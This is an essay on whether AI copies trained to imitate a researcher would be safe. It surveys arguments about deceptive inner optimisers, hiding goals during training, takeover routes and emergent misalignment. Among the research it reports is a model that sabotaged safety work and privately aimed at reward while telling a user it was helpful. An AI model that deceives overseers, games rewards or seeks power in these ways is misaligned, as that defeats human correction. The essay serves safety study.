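Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A program that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of anybody, and easy to tell apart from the people in its training data. Since training pushes the program towards being indistinguishable from those people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts such an outcome must defend every step of their reasoning with great care.

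One critic replied that nobody has ever had the power to rule everyone else, so there are no records of what a person would do with it. The critic added that some people would surely use it to subjugate the rest. Another reader answered that a ruler with no subjects would have nobody to praise him, and that no single imitation would become all-powerful overnight while many others existed. The critic's point weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, because a good imitation of a would-be dictator might seize power if it could, but even dictators mostly want subjects.

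### Goal-seekers inside the program

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments against them. Most involve an inner optimiser, a goal-seeking process that arises inside a trained program and may pursue something other than the training objective. None of the six arguments has gone through peer review, and two of the people who made them, Paul Christiano and Gwern Branwen, consider their own scenarios possible rather than likely.

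Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument from 2008 concerns a process that directs the program's attention. Applied to Brock, it runs:

1. To imitate Brock, a program has to predict what she would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to work out next.
3. Whatever makes these decisions must have a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to take control of humanity first and put all available resources into the goal.
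5. The process that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

When the copy has to predict Brock's verdict on a proof, the attention director might use its computing time on a doubtful lemma instead of on her mood that day. If Yudkowsky is right, the director might eventually work out that seizing every computer in the world would improve the prediction further.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a prediction is a short-term goal, and that world conquest makes more sense for long-term ones. Their main objection is that the director may not model its choices as affecting the outside world. In a simple model, a choice affects what the program computes next, and nothing matters once the prediction is finished. In a more complex model, the choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which might affect the outside world by some unintended route, such as a hardware fault.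 Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because manufacturers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effect until it produces its output. If learning favours simple explanations, the director will use the simple model and have no reason to look for a way to affect the outside world.

A defender of Yudkowsky could say that the director already needs a detailed picture of Earth, including its computers, to predict Brock, so the complex model requires nothing extra. The reply is that this picture covers only the choices the director actually makes. The director has to compare possible choices before making one, so it needs an additional rule that connects each possible choice to the state of one particular machine, and knowledge of physics doesn't supply that rule.

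This argument is convincing for a program that has seen only recordings of people and makes one prediction at a time, but less so for a copy at work, whose output goes to colleagues and whose later input includes their answers. If the developer keeps training the copy on records of its own work, a model that accounts for how the copy's output affects its later input might start to predict better. Nobody has measured how much more complex that model would be in a real network.

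### Would optimal behaviour be simpler to learn?

David Krueger's 2019 argument also depends on simplicity. Proving a theorem in the best possible way is simpler to describe than proving it as Brock would, because the second description has to include all her habits and blind spots. An imitation learner might therefore model some of her actions as the optimal pursuit of a goal. In a similar situation it would then pursue that goal optimally, which for most goals means taking control of humanity.

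Cohen and Hutter answer that a program clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell a human plan from an optimal one. Even people who work hard toward a goal don't take over the world first to make success more certain, so the record of human behaviour contradicts the shorter explanation that people plan optimally.

A calculation shows how quickly that could happen. Suppose the optimal explanation is 100 bits shorter, which gives it a starting advantage of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. It assigns each of Brock's recorded actions a probability of 0.5, while the human explanation assigns 0.6. The human explanation gains a factor of 1.2 with each action, so it catches up after:

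100 / log₂(1.2) ≈ 380 actions

If each keystroke counts as an action, Brock produces that many in a few minutes.

Krueger had in mind a neural network rather than an ideal statistician, and he pictured networks learning in sudden jumps. A network might then learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between. A developer who deploys only the finished program would avoid much of this danger, as long as training runs long enough for the network to learn those limits.

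It is harder to rule out an explanation in which Brock behaves like a human in every recorded situation but optimally in some situation that has never come up. No recording can refute this explanation, so the only reason to reject it is its extra length. Cohen and Hutter consider it strangely cumbersome because it has to specify the exceptions.

### Deception during training

The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. When a developer trains a neural network to imitate Brock, the developer uses each recorded action to adjust the network's weights slightly, making that action more probable. One network that would do well simulates her. Another contains an inner optimiser with a goal of its own and three correct beliefs: that it runs on a computer on Earth, that poor predictions would lead to changes in its weights, and that its output will affect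 the world after deployment. It predicts Brock faithfully until training ends, so that training won't change its goal, and then acts on that goal. The developer can't tell the two networks apart by their performance in training.

Cohen and Hutter object to people citing Hubinger's examples as evidence about imitation, because the examples concern agents trained with rewards. They also doubt that the three beliefs would arise. Training keeps an inner optimiser only if it helps with the current prediction, and it can do that without knowing about a world that continues after the next weight update or having a view about which part of the world is "itself".

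They also argue that the optimiser couldn't protect itself from being changed by training. Some other part of the network has to work out what Brock would do, and during training the optimiser only approves the answer, which takes no intelligence. Changes that improve the predictions would therefore gradually turn the optimiser into something useful, or into something that always approves. It couldn't steer these changes, because approving is the only choice that keeps it hidden.

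The two jobs might share the same weights, which complicates matters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that identifies the subject of a picture or the artist in a sound recording. If its developer stops training it on sound, it gradually loses the ability to recognise artists. Cohen and Hutter expect an unused ability to scheme to decay in the same way, but admit that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers design future networks.

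Nobody knows how fast such decay would be, so a short training run is less reassuring than a long one. The point about beliefs is also weaker for a copy built on a language model. The model's training text describes computers, training and deployment at length, so it could represent all three beliefs without any inner optimiser, though it would still need a goal that made them matter.

### Demons, stories and plans

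In Christiano's scenario, a predictor considers many worlds that could have produced its data. In one of them, intelligent beings broadcast a sequence identical to Brock's record, in case a predictor is simulating them, and later insert errors that give them influence over the real world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick her record from those of all the worlds worth influencing. A predictor could make the same choice directly, and the explanation would be shorter without the beings.

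Branwen imagined a program that treats its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligence, and continues the story to the end. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if somebody arranged it, as the makers of ChaosGPT did. Even then, the program would be imitating a human author, who can describe a character conquering the world but can't write a plan for it that would work.

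In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a program that can imitate people who plan must itself be able to plan, and the paper also treats this as a route to takeover. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine receives a goal and a list of possible actions with their effects, and returns a plan. If the copy works out which emails Brock would send to order computers, the plan exists in memory, but nothing has yet sent the emails. The copy also needs only human planning, which is decent but a bit lazy.

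### The alien actress

Yudkowsky also argues that an imitation could be dangerous even without a separate saboteur inside the program. He compares a language model to an alien actress who plays a human character. She can predict what drunk people in a bar would say without being drunk, and play a kind person without being kind.

He also thinks she would have to be cleverer than her characters. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting human text is harder than being a human. For example, when Brock runs an experiment, she reads the result off a screen and writes it in her notes. A program that predicts her notes word by word has to work out the result before seeing it. A program trying to do this well for thousands of scientists would benefit from understanding nature better than any of them. Such a program could be far more capable than Brock and resemble her only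 on the surface.

A reader of the post replied that human brains also learn partly by reducing errors in predicting sensory input. With no limit on performance, that task is about as general and difficult as predicting text. Since humans also learn from a demanding objective, such an objective doesn't by itself produce an alien mind.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional dialogue about the actress. Simplicia, the optimist, thinks the actress is safe as long as she stays in character. She cites networks that were trained on part of the addition table for a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers looked inside the networks and found they had learned a real method, which also gave correct answers to sums that weren't in the training data. Training on examples can therefore determine what a network does in cases outside those examples.

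Doomimir, the pessimist, answers that goodness, unlike these sums, doesn't have one consistent solution. He mentions a con man who repays a $5 loan because he hopes to borrow more. Simplicia objects that if the actress differs from her character, the difference must show up in her behaviour under some conditions. Doomimir agrees that it will, but not that anyone will survive when it does.

They also disagree about a program that learned to fetch a coin at the right-hand edge of a video game level. When the designers moved the coin, the program still went right. Putting the coin in random places in about 2% of the training games was enough to correct this. Simplicia finds the failure unsurprising and easy to fix, but Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted it. Brock's developer would have the same problem, because he can add training cases only for the failures he thinks of.

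Cole Wyeth's brain-recording scheme addresses the same worry by making Brock's next action fully predictable from the program's input, so that predicting her takes no more computation than simulating her once. Without such recordings, prediction can take far more computation than a single simulation. A program that estimated probabilities only by running simulations would need about a million runs to produce a one-in-a-million sentence once.

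Wyeth's reply assumes complete recordings of Brock's brain and of everything that reaches her, and that random noise in the brain doesn't change her choice. Even if simulating Brock were just as easy as some other calculation that gives the same answers, training might find the other calculation. The reply therefore removes one reason to expect a cleverer and stranger mind, but it doesn't guarantee a simulation of Brock.

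### Good on average, wrong when it matters

Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on an advanced imitation learner imitating people well. Training measures how well it does this on average across the recorded behaviour, and an average can hide rare failures. Suppose one decision in a million gives the copy a chance to do lasting damage. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen decisions has only a 1% chance of including one. But if a developer runs a thousand copies that each make a thousand decisions a day, the copies will face one such decision a day on average.

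Caution may also transfer to new situations less well than skill does. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared programs that imitate a safe teacher with programs that imitate one that does the same tasks but ignores safety. It tested them on a simple simulated control system, a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid dangerous areas or cope with disturbances, and customer-management tasks done by a Llama 3.2 language model. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. If the same is true of people, a copy of Brock that moves to a new kind of project might keep much of her competence but lose some of her caution.

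Better learning algorithms may not help. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If an ideal predictor given the same pictures would make the same mistake, the problem is in the data, and somebody has to supply more information. Brock has withheld only two findings, so even an ideal predictor might not work out what they had in common.

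Cohen and Hutter themselves reached a more pessimistic result, together with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analysed an ideal imitator that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives shorter ones more weight. Take any explanation that fits Brock's record, and add a clause: after some event that has never happened before, stop acting like Brock and pursue a given goal almost as effectively as possible. The event could be the first day of 2030. Until then, both versions make identical predictions, so no recording made before 2030 can favour one over the other. If the clause takes Δ extra bits to write, the altered version keeps at least this share of the original's weight:

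2^(−Δ)

This is the same strangely cumbersome explanation, which an ideal imitator can't rule out. With Δ = 100, its share is about 10⁻³⁰, so an imitator left to itself would practically never act on it. The result is therefore compatible with the claim that imitation alone is probably safe.

The danger comes when a developer builds an agent that seeks rewards and uses the imitator to restrain it. A common restraint limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and the imitator's. For example, switching to a new behaviour might add about 100 bits to the divergence once, after which the agent can continue that behaviour indefinitely and add almost nothing more. Cohen and colleagues proved that there is always a near-optimal policy of this kind with limited divergence from the imitator, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

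More recordings hardly help. An event that appears in the record can no longer serve as the trigger, but there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. As the record grows, the length of the shortest description of such an event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Cohen and colleagues then tried a weaker version on a real model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a chat and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Over each chat, the agent could depart from Mixtral's own predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A limit of 10 nats still lets the agent adopt behaviour that Mixtral produces in about one chat in 22,000.

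The agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which earned the agent a neutral score of 0.5, apparently more than it could reliably get by talking. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent could stay silent throughout the chat, and with 10 it did so part of the time. The researchers doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's chats to the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

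The experiment showed that an agent can routinely do something an imitator would be very unlikely to do. However, the resulting behaviour, a silent teacher, wasn't catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test whether the best way to earn rewards is usually simple to describe.

The paper recommends using the imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), which defers to Brock when unsure. If her true policy is among its candidates, the imitator assigns zero probability to any action she would never take. Keeping an agent close to this imitator would keep it at least as close to Brock. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a group of ordinary models where a catastrophe is possible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also uses an agent's unavoidable uncertainty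 to stop it from taking dangerous new courses of action on its own.

### Does passing a Turing test settle it?

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* tries to close the gap between average and rare situations by assuming a much stricter test. It supposes that for every person there is a machine that no detector can tell from that person by its output over, say, a year. The detector may combine people and machines and use up to 10³⁰ calculations.

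In the thought experiment, such machines then replace the people who run the world, one at a time, starting with the president of the United States. If a replacement measurably changed events, the rest of the world would have worked as a detector, which contradicts the assumption. In the end machines hold every position of power and the world turns out as it would have under human government, which the post counts as alignment.

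A critic compared this to hiring a bank teller. If an applicant passes a trustworthiness test and then empties the vault, it is no use saying afterwards that he failed, because the point of the test is to find out beforehand. An AI system that recognises a test could behave like Brock until nobody is watching. The post's author replied that such a system would not satisfy the definition, which is a mathematical property, like a building's centre of mass, and not a procedure. The critic asked what use the definition was if it only meant that an aligned AI is aligned. The author answered that it means something else, because a human given the chance might also kill people, and a copy only has to match that probability.

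The author is right that this property is meaningful, but the proof doesn't help a developer tell whether a particular program has it. The author suggests looking for the smallest program that mimics a person, since it would have no room for exotic behaviour. This again relies on simplicity, which makes hidden exceptions improbable but doesn't rule them out.

The proof also has gaps. Undetectable differences can add up. If each replacement raises the probability of some disaster by one in a billion, 8 billion replacements could make it almost certain. The rest of the world also can't serve as the detector for a whole year, because the proof limits the detector to 10³⁰ calculations. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second for each brain, 8 billion people would reach that limit in about 35 hours. The author concedes that a smaller detector would make the proof less tidy.

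### Dangers that remain with a good imitation

The standard in that post would allow human extinction if human government was going to cause it anyway. Cohen and Hutter claim instead that an imitator is unlikely to cause extinction through its own actions, because people don't behave like that. They don't claim that an imitator that behaves exactly as people do would be harmless.

A faithful copy of Brock could approve a flawed safety measure because she would have approved it. If the measure was supposed to contain a dangerous AI system, people could die even though the copy never sought power. Someone could also steal the copy and deceive it about the purpose of its work, or train an imitator on a person who wants to cause harm. "Very few" people would accept extinction, but a developer could make a million copies of one who would.

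The argument also doesn't cover a copy that a developer later trains for something other than imitation. Steven Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are all kind to the ghosts. If its developer then trains it to maximise the score, it will quickly stop being kind. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider capable agents that plan for the long term a real extinction risk. They want regulators to restrict such agents without placing the same burden on imitation learners. Leading language models don't fit neatly into either group, because their developers first train them to predict human text and then train them further with rewards.

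## Do language models become human-like by learning from human text?

Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. At that stage it is an imitation learner, like one trained on Brock's files, except that it imitates millions of people. It learns to continue a physicist's lecture, a teenager's complaint or a swindler's email in the style of the person who wrote it. The developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful and honest assistant. They also reward it for succeeding at tasks such as programming, whether or not a person would have done them the same way.

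Predicting text makes a model more like people in general. Assistant training makes it more like a character its developers designed, and rewarding it for success can move it away from human patterns altogether.

### One character out of many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users talk to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

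If this is right, the Assistant should have some human traits that nobody trained it to have. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the post, reports that Claude once promised to bring snacks to Anthropic's staff and said it would be wearing a blazer and tie. But Anthropic also trains Claude to respond warmly, so not all of its human-like behaviour comes from human text.

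Language models can sound human, but they resemble people less closely in the choices they make. Most of the models that Zhang and Ma tested rarely refused a vaccine that many people refuse. The follow-up to Centaur traced part of the gap between models' and people's choices in its experiments to the training that comes after text prediction.

### How rewards change what a model has imitated

Steven Byrnes's Pac-Man player learns to be kind to the ghosts by imitating people, and loses that kindness when its developer trains it on the score. Developers often try to limit such changes by maximising the reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator. For a single choice, the best policy is then:

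π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the imitator gave to action a, and r(a) is the reward for it. Suppose the imitator spares a ghost 99% of the time. If eating the ghost earns β more than sparing it, the player still spares it 97% of the time. If eating it earns 10β more, the player spares it only about 0.4% of the time, so the imitated kindness survives only when abandoning it earns little extra reward.

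Byrnes used the example against Cole Wyeth's proposal for a copy that keeps learning as it works. Wyeth replied that he would train the copy by imitation alone, so it would have no score to maximise.

AlphaZero is a program that gets better at chess by playing against itself. Byrnes then asked whether an imitator trained on AlphaZero's rise to grandmaster level could keep improving until it played far better than any human. Wyeth thought an ordinary network with fixed weights certainly couldn't, but a future imitation learner could if it played about as many games as AlphaZero. Byrnes doubts even that. Wyeth's reply therefore depends on a kind of learner that nobody has built, and it doesn't apply to today's language models, which companies train with rewards.

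Those rewards can also change behaviour that they don't directly reinforce. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans described an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. In some cases, when a user asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its only goal was to get as much reward as possible, then answered that its goal was to be helpful.

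### From insecure code to a bad character

Evans and his colleagues had already found a similar effect, which they called emergent misalignment, without rewards. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write code with security flaws and then asked them about other subjects. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), the trained version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it said AI should enslave humanity.

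The team's earlier post, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues), reports ten training runs on insecure code and six on each of three alternatives: secure code, insecure code for educational purposes, and data that produced "jailbroken" models, which comply with harmful requests. None of the three alternatives led to misaligned answers on the same questions. The educational version is the most informative because writing insecure code for a class doesn't suggest bad character.

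Evans's leading explanation is that the training changes what kind of character the assistant is. As an illustration, let the model start with three possible assistants: an honest one with a weight of 0.989, a generally malicious one with 0.010, and one that is malicious only about code with 0.001. Each malicious assistant would write a given insecure answer with probability 0.5, and the honest one with probability 0.05. After ten such answers, the weights are proportional to:

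honest: 0.989 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

generally malicious: 0.010 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵

malicious only about code: 0.001 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The generally malicious assistant now has 91% of the total weight. The insecure code fits both malicious assistants equally well, so which of them has more weight depends only on their starting weights. Evans suggests that human writing contains few people who write malicious Python but are good in every other way.

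Real models are less consistent than this. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answer to about 80% of the selected questions, and Evans says nobody has a full explanation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

A model can also learn to behave badly in only one setting. Evans's team trained one on ordinary recipes mixed with a few poisonous ones, and every poisonous recipe contained fish or seafood. When someone asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

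Researchers have found traces of these characters inside the networks. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a tool that splits a network's activity into features, many of which people can label. In four openly available models, misalignment training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened ones related to safety and the assistant's identity. Adjusting single features could raise an aligned model's rate of misalignment to as much as 62%, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. This is decent evidence that the models represent character in terms people recognise, but the researchers didn't compare these features with anything in a human brain.

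Vetter and colleagues also found that further training on documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on the same content did after a model rewrote it as instructions and responses. This suggests that a model can learn from a villain's writing without answering as a villain, and that training on the assistant's own replies influences its character more.

Training on harmful data may also damage a model's ability to play anyone else. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that it can make the model's characters less rich and less distinct from one another. The researchers tested this by having models answer questionnaires as various people before and after such training. If they are right, faulty training data could leave a developer with both a worse assistant and a worse starting point for a digital twin of Brock.

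### Carlsmith on alien motives

In these experiments, the models came to resemble recognisably bad people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more worried about motives that resemble nobody's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, summarises the argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* roughly as follows:

1. AI systems built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
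2. What such a system most wants will be a world that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system with these drives could take over the world and create what it wants.
4. Building superintelligence this way would therefore lead to a worthless world.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise. Evolution couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes, whereas language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks the early understanding makes it more likely to care. He also complains that people treat a chatbot's strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

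Other evidence supports the premise that current systems have alien motives. In a test for scheming, an OpenAI model's private reasoning repeated odd phrases about "illusions" and "disclaim marinade", which Carlsmith found creepy. He thinks the premise is quite plausible, and accepts it for the sake of argument.

Carlsmith denies that doom follows. The argument for doom assumes a system that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can. If such a system's values were slightly wrong, that might be enough to ruin the future, whether the values were human or alien. Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build a system like that yet. He would rather have AI that follows instructions and rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. He compares such an AI to a person who refuses to lie now even if her refusal will lead her to tell five lies later. She isn't trying to minimise lies in the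 world, so she has no reason to seize power to prevent them.

Small differences in motive may matter less for this kind of system. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI is still safe if schmonesty also matches honesty in the cases where the AI could do serious damage, or if its mistakes in those cases don't involve seeking power. Image classifiers similarly make mistakes that no person would make, yet most can recognise a cat in a new photograph.

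Human-like motives would still help, because people can predict them better. Developers have to test an AI where it can't do much harm before they trust it where it can, and strange motives make it harder to judge whether that trust is justified. Carlsmith therefore thinks human-likeness matters more as systems become more capable. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in a superintelligence, and wants AI systems to help researchers find an alternative first.

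Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith hopes developers can make a system more capable while it has no chance to do serious harm, then test it before giving it that chance. He compares this to getting to know a brain emulation before trusting it with something important, and not giving it a drug that makes it cleverer just as it receives that trust. If capabilities jump suddenly, developers may not be able to separate the increase in capability from the first chance to do serious harm.

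He also concedes that a system with a long-term task may find a harmful method that its rules don't cover. If Brock's company told an AI to earn money for ten years without lying, the AI might find a way to seize power without telling a lie, and human-like honesty wouldn't prevent this either.

### Building in social instincts

Byrnes works on a different route to human-like AI. He expects that someone may build "brain-like AGI", which would learn continually from rewards as he thinks people do, with programmers writing the rule that determines the rewards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers basing that rule on two human drives. What he calls Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when she thinks a friend is happy. Approval Reward makes her feel good when she thinks a friend is pleased with her, and grows into pride and respect for social norms.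 In simplified form, the rule would be:

R = s × S + a × A

S is how happy the AI believes people are, A is how pleased it believes they are with the AI, and the weights s and a determine how strong each drive is. If s is too large, the AI might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. If the approval drive dominates, it might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes thinks a good balance probably exists, but nobody knows what it is. He would leave spite and the urge to pick fights out of the AI.

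The AI would also have to sympathise with the right things, since people's sympathy can miss other people or extend to teddy bears. Another worry is that people behave well partly because they might get caught if they didn't, whereas a superintelligence could be sure of getting away with it. Byrnes answers that some people are honest out of pride, even when nobody would find out. He thinks such motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if they develop in a particular way.

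His favourite version is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Its honesty would come from an innate dislike of confusion rather than from rewards for approval, because he expects an AI trained that way to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He admits that the description resembles his own temperament. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but finds the alternatives worse.

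### A human-like mind without Brock's judgement

If Byrnes's method worked, it would give an AI a certain human temperament. He points out that some people are helping to reduce the danger from AI while others are making it worse, so he wants a theory of how differences in innate drives produce different adults. No existing theory is detailed enough to guide a programmer. Even an AI with exactly Brock's innate drives would lack her fifteen years of research and whatever she learned from them about withholding results.

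A language model can take on a person's character from very little data if it has already learned a lot about that person. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler, such as his tastes in soup and music. None mentioned his name or politics. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and talked about expanding Germany's territory. The method also worked with US presidents, including early ones with much less written about them. But Brock isn't famous, and 90 facts about her tastes would fit many people. The model would probably fill in the rest from what it has learned about alignment researchers in general.

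It could also add loyalties that Brock doesn't have. Evans's team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user said they might invest in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A human employee might well show the same bias. The bias could affect how a copy of Brock built on Claude judges Anthropic's safety claims.

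## How could a copy be tested before anyone relies on its judgement?

If somebody suspected that a copy of Brock was too kind to Anthropic, the developer could easily check by giving Brock and the copy the same safety claim under different companies' names and seeing whether the name changes either verdict. Nobody will suspect most faults in advance, so the developer also needs tests that can find unexpected problems. The quickest use decisions Brock has already made, and the slowest take months.

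### Old decisions and new ones

The developer can leave some of Brock's past decisions out of the training data, then ask the copy to make them. The copy should get only the information she had at the time, because later emails often reveal what she decided. This is harder for a copy built on a language model, which may already have been trained on the papers that resulted from those decisions.

*Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes professional competence, which is the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgement a system represents. A copy could decide every case sensibly without deciding as Brock would. The paper suggests comparing the copy with an agent that knows only the person's preferences. If a chatbot given one page about Brock predicts her decisions as well as the copy does, the test shows no benefit from giving the copy the rest of her files.

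New cases are better, because no record of the outcome exists yet. Brock and the copy each decide without seeing the other's answer. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, using recorded video calls between strangers who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. The researchers made AI twins of 710 people from their other calls, had the twins of each pair hold a first conversation, and asked each twin how much it liked its partner. They sealed their first set of predictions before looking at the real ratings.

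The twins' average rating for a pair correlated at 0.277 with the real average. The correlation was only 0.321 when the same model read the real call, so a simulated call could hardly have done much better. The correlation disappeared when the researchers substituted another pair's conversation, but most of it remained when they gave the model a description of the wrong person for the rating step. The model was mostly rating how well a conversation had gone, which it could do without information about the person whose opinion it was supposed to give.

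The twins did much worse at individual judgement. They picked which of the two people liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, which is close to chance. The people's own past ratings did slightly better, at 56%. Brock's developer could use the same swap by giving the copy a colleague's files and asking it to predict Brock's decisions. If the predictions are as good as those made from Brock's own files, the copy has learned how alignment researchers decide in general.

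### How much disagreement to expect

As with the survey twins, the developer has to judge the copy's agreement with Brock against her own consistency. To measure her consistency, the developer can give her pairs of cases that differ only in names and other incidental details, far enough apart that she doesn't recognise the second. Suppose she gives the same verdict in 80 of 100 pairs, and the copy agrees with her in 76 of 100 cases. A perfect copy would agree with her in about 80 on average, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The developer would need roughly 1,700 pairs and 1,700 cases to reliably detect a real gap of four points.

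The direction of the disagreements can reveal a problem much sooner. A perfect copy would publish where Brock withholds about as often as it withholds where she publishes. Suppose the copy agrees with her in 80 of 100 cases, but in 18 of the 20 disagreements it publishes and she withholds. A perfect copy would produce a split at least this uneven by chance only about once in 2,500 tests. The copy is almost certainly less cautious than Brock, even though its overall score is what a perfect copy would get.

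### Colleagues, reasons and strange cases

Colleagues who know Brock can read unlabelled verdicts and try to tell hers from the copy's. People may overestimate how hard such judges are to fool. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports that the researchers in the Dennett experiment predicted that experts would succeed 80% of the time, but the actual rate was 51%.

An editor should first rewrite both sets of verdicts in the same plain style, so that colleagues can't rely on Brock's phrasing. Style is a poor guide to judgement. When Ye and colleagues adjusted their twins to talk more like their owners, the predictions of real liking didn't improve, and in a later, exploratory round they got worse. Some of the adjusted twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of their calls.

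The developer can also ask one of Brock's close collaborators to write the verdicts he thinks she would give, like the friends who posed as the target in the game that Wellyanto and colleagues ran. If Brock's colleagues can't tell the collaborator from her either, their failure to spot the copy means little. If they can really pick the right person 65% of the time, as players did against the program in that game, the test would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than guessing.

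Matching verdicts can rest on different reasons. Suppose Brock and the copy both withhold a finding, and both write that an attacker could use it within a week. The developer can change the case so that an attack would take ten years. If Brock now publishes and the copy still withholds, the copy's stated reason didn't decide its verdict. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test. When they told each twin its owner's average past rating, the twins' ratings correlated with their owners' at 0.284. When they supplied somebody else's average instead, the correlation fell to 0.005. The twins were relying on the number instead of weighing it against the conversation.

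Some test cases should be unlike anything in Brock's record. Zanichelli and colleagues rank behaviour in unfamiliar situations highest on their scale of what an emulation can do, above full success in familiar ones. People who don't know Brock could write these cases, perhaps about an AI system that asks its owners not to delete it. Some of the cases should contain no question, such as a folder of results with a hazard buried in it, to test whether Brock and the copy each raise the problem unprompted.

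### Six months apart

The developer should repeat the tests after Brock and the copy have worked separately for months. If the copy is frozen, any new pattern of disagreement comes from changes in Brock, and the copy is simply out of date. If the copy can learn, the disagreement might come from ordinary development or from a fault, and the developer can narrow down the cause:

1. Restore the version saved on the first day and give it the disputed case. If it disagrees with what Brock said about that case on the first day, the fault may have been there from the start.
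2. If they agreed then, let Brock and the current copy read whatever changed the other's mind. A disagreement that disappears was about information.
3. If it remains, start ten copies from the saved version and give each six months of different work.

Ordinary development depends on experience. A copy that spends the six months on experiments nobody can replicate should become more suspicious, and one whose projects all succeed perhaps less so. If the work is varied enough that each copy is equally likely to shift either way, all ten would shift in the same direction by chance only once in 512 trials. A shared shift could come from a faulty update rule or from something in the copies' common situation, such as knowing that they are software. In either case, relying on them for long would be risky. Brock's own change over the same period shows roughly how much development to expect, which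 also helps to detect value drift.

### What 3,000 successes prove

Suppose the copy then makes 3,000 decisions without a serious failure. If it fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that limit, a thousand copies making ten decisions each per day could still produce ten failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million trials without a failure. If Brock has to check the decisions herself and spends three days on each, even 3,000 would take her more than 37 working years.

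Independent trials are hard to get. If the 3,000 trials are 30 situations worded a hundred ways each, and the wording makes no difference, the developer has only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10%.

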